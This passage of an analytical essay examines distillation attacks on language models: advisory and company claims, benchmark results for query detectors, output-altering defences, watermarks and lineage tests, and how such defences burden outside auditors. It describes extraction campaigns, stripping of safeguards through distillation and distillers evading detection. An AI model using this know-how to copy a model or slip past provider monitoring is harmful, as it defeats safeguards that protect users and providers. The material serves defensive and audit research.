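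A government advisory carries more authority than a company's blog post, but it isn't independent confirmation if the agencies relied on the same companies' records. The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without explaining how the agencies know. The dates in the DeepSeek entry are also inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek drew on American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 was released in early 2025. But the American models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but those two American models would still be too recent for the stated period.

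### How much the copying contributed

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' advances depend in significant part on it. Showing that the companies collected answers is not enough to establish either claim. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's February post, treats the size of the performance benefit as the central question. It also notes that prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini, so drawing on a closed model was not unusual.

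The February figure for DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges, is smaller than the roughly 200,000 answers that GAD's developers collected from GPT-5-Chat for their experiments. A sample of that size can teach a model a style or a narrow skill but is unlikely to explain the abilities of a leading model. The September figure of 151 million exchanges is harder to dismiss, because that many could supply much of the data for a model's post-training.

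The number of exchanges collected can't by itself establish how much the accused companies gained. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's abilities depend partly on the computing power available to train it, as well as on how many outputs it learns from. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This makes a large benefit plausible, but it doesn't show that the accused companies obtained one. A direct test would train the same model with and without the collected answers, and only the companies could do that for their own models.

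Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It competes with these companies, supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips, and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. This is a reason to want other evidence for its claims about cause, though not to reject its account of the traffic, which it is well placed to observe.

### Do safeguards carry over?

Anthropic said in February that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. By September it was saying that the safeguards do not transfer. Whether that is true depends on which safeguards Anthropic means.

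Some safeguards operate outside the model. A provider may run a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests, or ban accounts that keep making them. A surrogate can't copy these safeguards, because they aren't part of the distribution it learns. Anyone who distils Claude and wants similar protection has to build it again.

Refusals are different, since the target model generates them and they can appear in the training data. In Hasan's experiments, surrogates matched their targets on whether to refuse about 87% of the time. But surrogate and target came from the same model family, and the surrogate could have refused much the same requests before training. If the training data contains no refusals, whether the surrogate refuses will depend on the safety training of its base model and on whatever its developer adds later. The September claim is therefore too broad for refusals, though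 it describes a real risk.

Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a student model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. This would follow if general reasoning skill transfers and improves everything else. The report gives no figures or comparison with the student before distillation, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues can't show this either, because none of its six tests measures refusals. A useful test would give the same harmful requests to the target model and to the student before and after distillation, with each model's external filters switched off.

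### Spotting the queries

Providers can try to stop extraction before the model answers. A single request for a careful data analysis looks innocent, but Anthropic treats tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts as a sign of distillation. It looks for high volume in a few subjects, repetitive wording, and content that would be valuable for training, and combines this with account data such as payment methods and timing.

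Liu and colleagues tested three detectors that examine only the text of queries, in batches of 50. One uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure introduced earlier for comparing two models' outputs, to compare each batch with ordinary traffic. SEAT checks for pairs of unusually similar queries, and PRADA checks for unusual distances between queries.

| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Ordinary batches flagged |
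|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

The detectors MMD and SEAT caught every batch of queries from QEDKS, whose templates and follow-ups make its queries similar. They caught almost none from plain fine-tuning, which took 80% of its queries from real conversations. Such queries are hard to detect from their text alone because they are the kind that users ordinarily send. A provider would need other evidence, such as the number of accounts or how they are paid for.

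The false-alarm rates are very imprecise because the researchers tested only four batches of ordinary traffic. PRADA's 25% rate comes from a false alarm on one batch. Even a detector with no false alarms in four batches could have a true rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

### Answers that teach less

A provider can also change what it returns so that the answer still helps the customer but is worse training material. The simplest way is to withhold information. Anthropic shows summaries of Claude's reasoning for this reason, and in its own test the summaries lowered the student model's score by 8.6 points. Summaries leave the final answer intact but give customers less information for checking how the model reached it.

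Other methods alter the text itself. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) uses gradients from a stand-in student to estimate how much each candidate token would harm a student trained on it, and adds a bonus to the log-probabilities of the harmful tokens. Suppose two words would serve a reader equally well and each has a probability of 0.5. If training on the second would hurt the student, a bonus of 1 raises its probability to 0.73. The bonus has to stay small because a large one would make the answers worse for everyone. DOGe retrains the model's final layer so that its output is harder to learn from, and Trace Rewriting uses a language model to rewrite each answer before the customer receives it.

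Liu and colleagues tested all three methods with a different pair, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and the untuned Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate. The table gives the surrogate's capability after training on 1,000 answers:

| Attack | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

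QEDKS lost 3.5 points of capability when it trained on answers from ADS, and its fidelity fell from 0.142 to −0.074. No other combination changed capability by much more than a point, and in two of them the defence slightly helped the surrogate. Liu and colleagues conclude that a defence's effect depends on the attack.

These small effects don't prove that the defences failed. A defence can at most remove what the surrogate would otherwise have learned, and that amount is unknown without a capability score for the Qwen model before fine-tuning. If plain fine-tuning had added only one point, a loss of one point would mean complete protection. The benchmark also measures the surrogates rather than the altered answers, so it doesn't show how much worse the defences would make the answers for paying customers.

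### Marks that a trained copy inherits

Other defences are meant to help the provider prove later where a surrogate's skill came from, without reducing that skill. A common text watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to mark part of the vocabulary at each step, then makes the marked tokens more likely. The version that Liu and colleagues tested marks a quarter of the vocabulary and adds 2 to the marked tokens' log-probabilities. When the model has no preference among tokens, this raises the share of marked tokens from 25% to 71%.

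A surrogate trained on watermarked text may pick up a weak preference for the marked tokens. Suppose it chooses them 27% of the time instead of 25%. Over 10,000 tokens, the excess is 4.6 times the standard error, which would hardly ever happen by chance. To run this test, the owner needs only the suspect model's text and the watermark key. Researchers call a watermark that survives training radioactive.

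In the benchmark it didn't survive. The researchers computed a p-value for each surrogate, meaning the probability of a signal at least that strong if there were no inherited mark:

| Attack | p-value, trained on unmarked answers | p-value, trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The QEDKS row is the most worrying because the surrogate trained without the watermark produced a result that should occur by chance about once in 38 million tests. An owner who tested only a suspect model would have taken this as overwhelming proof of copying. The p-value calculation must rest on an assumption that this surrogate's text violated, though the paper doesn't identify it. With SODA, a 5% threshold would have flagged this surrogate and missed the one trained on watermarked text.

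Two other marks did no better. GINSEW hides a periodic pattern in the token probabilities and checks the suspect's output for the pattern's frequency. The signal was effectively zero in every case, at around 10⁻²⁰ or less. ADFP, another keyed mark, returned exactly zero for two of the three attacks. For the third, QEDKS, its signal was far too weak to count as evidence.

The marks hardly affected capability, so they probably would not deter copying on their own. Attempts to remove them before training lowered the surrogate's capability by 0.1 to 11.4 points and eliminated most of its fidelity. These attempts showed little about how durable the marks are, because there was no clear inherited signal to remove.

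All of these surrogates were trained on only 1,000 answers, so a mark too faint to learn from that many might be obvious after 10 million, which is closer to the scale of the reported campaigns. The false alarm is harder to explain by the small sample, because it arose without any marked data. A court or regulator should ask to see results from the same test on models that certainly didn't copy the target, preferably ones trained in a similar way to the suspect.

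### Testing a model's descent

A lineage test needs no advance marking. DuFFin, the one that Liu and colleagues tried, asks the target and the suspect the same multiple-choice questions and counts how often they choose the same option. A copy should agree with its original more often than an unrelated model does. They used 508 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target:

| Model | Trained on the target's answers? | Agreement with the target |
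|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained surrogate | No | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | Yes | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Yes | 25.2% |

The AUROC was 0.167, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is partly because one of the comparison models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comes from the same developer and generation as the target and so resembles it. But even Mistral, from another company, agreed with the target more often than two of the three copies did. Skilled models often agree because both are right, so the test would be fairer if it gave more weight to shared mistakes.

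Plain fine-tuning on 1,000 of the target's answers lowered the surrogate's agreement with the target from 27.8% to 25.2%. By this measure the surrogate had copied none of the target's behaviour, so a test of descent had no influence to detect. Ko and colleagues correctly identified the teachers of publicly released distilled models from the models' writing, which suggests that lineage is detectable when training leaves enough of a trace.

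### The claimed fall of 90 to 99%

Anthropic uses several of these defences together. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence suggested distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The company was counting reasoning tokens, which had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

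许 describes three layers of protection. Newer models restrict access to the hidden reasoning, and accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation before it. Two classifiers then block attempts to extract the reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

The claim is plausible, but it comes from the company's own count, which includes only the extraction it detects. A distiller who learns to avoid detection would look the same in the figures as one who gave up. Others may have switched to a competitor's model, as Anthropic says Zhipu did when stronger safeguards on one Claude model hindered it. The count of reasoning tokens also leaves out final answers, which remain available and are still somewhat useful for training.

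A large percentage fall can still leave a lot of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain. Even a 99% fall would leave about 1.5 million, several times the number of answers that GAD's developers used.

These measures also affect ordinary users. The classifiers have a reported false-positive rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million. If only one request in 1,000 is a real attempt, about half of the blocked requests could be innocent. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so some customers pay for answers they never receive. Some developers have had to update their software to work with the restrictions on editing. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic.

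### Outside auditors need the same queries

An auditor's requests can look much like a distiller's. Fitting a surrogate for detection takes thousands of answers, deletion tests use long runs of nearly identical prompts, and measuring a rare behaviour can take millions of samples. Anthropic's classifiers check for high volume, repetitive wording and a narrow subject, and a provider can't tell a query's purpose from its text.

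If the provider blocks the auditor openly, the audit stops but its earlier results remain valid. Secretly changing the answers is worse because it biases the results without the auditor knowing. Suppose a model recommends its maker's products in 20% of answers. The provider suspects the auditor of distillation and answers half of the auditor's requests with an altered version that recommends those products only 10% of the time. The auditor will measure 15%, and collecting more answers will make that figure look more precise without correcting it.

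This is a practical concern because the American agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Anthropic had already tried something similar for a related purpose. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted its June announcement that Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with developing competing models, which Anthropic's terms of service forbid. The company planned to do this without telling users, by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small fine-tuned correction. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

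Anthropic soon reversed the decision. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted the company calling the hidden limits "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and programs using the interface would receive a reason for the refusal. Auditors can work with this if they record the notices; otherwise they will attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

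Other defences hinder audits even when nobody suspects the auditor. Input attribution by deletion requires deleting one sentence and keeping everything else the same. But a new account can no longer edit an earlier message in a conversation and keep the reasoning that followed it. The auditor has to rerun the conversation, which mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of new reasoning. Summaries also hinder audits, because the auditor can't check them against what the model wrote.

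Terms of use also leave researchers unsure whether they may build surrogates. A surrogate that scores text for a detector doesn't compete with Claude, but it is built the same way as a competing model, so a ban on training with a model's outputs could cover both. A company that wants to copy the model may hide its identity and accept the risk of breaking the terms. A university usually can't do either, so a rule that only slows the company down may keep the university from building a surrogate at all.

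Providers could approve researchers in advance and exempt their accounts from blocking and altered answers. Anthropic said in February that distillers most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and that it had tightened checks on all three. Approval also lets the provider decide who may audit it. An exemption would be more useful if the provider published its criteria and guaranteed in writing that approved auditors receive the same model as everyone else. Auditors could check that guarantee by sending some of the same prompts through ordinary customers' accounts, with the provider's permission, and comparing the answers with the tests described earlier.
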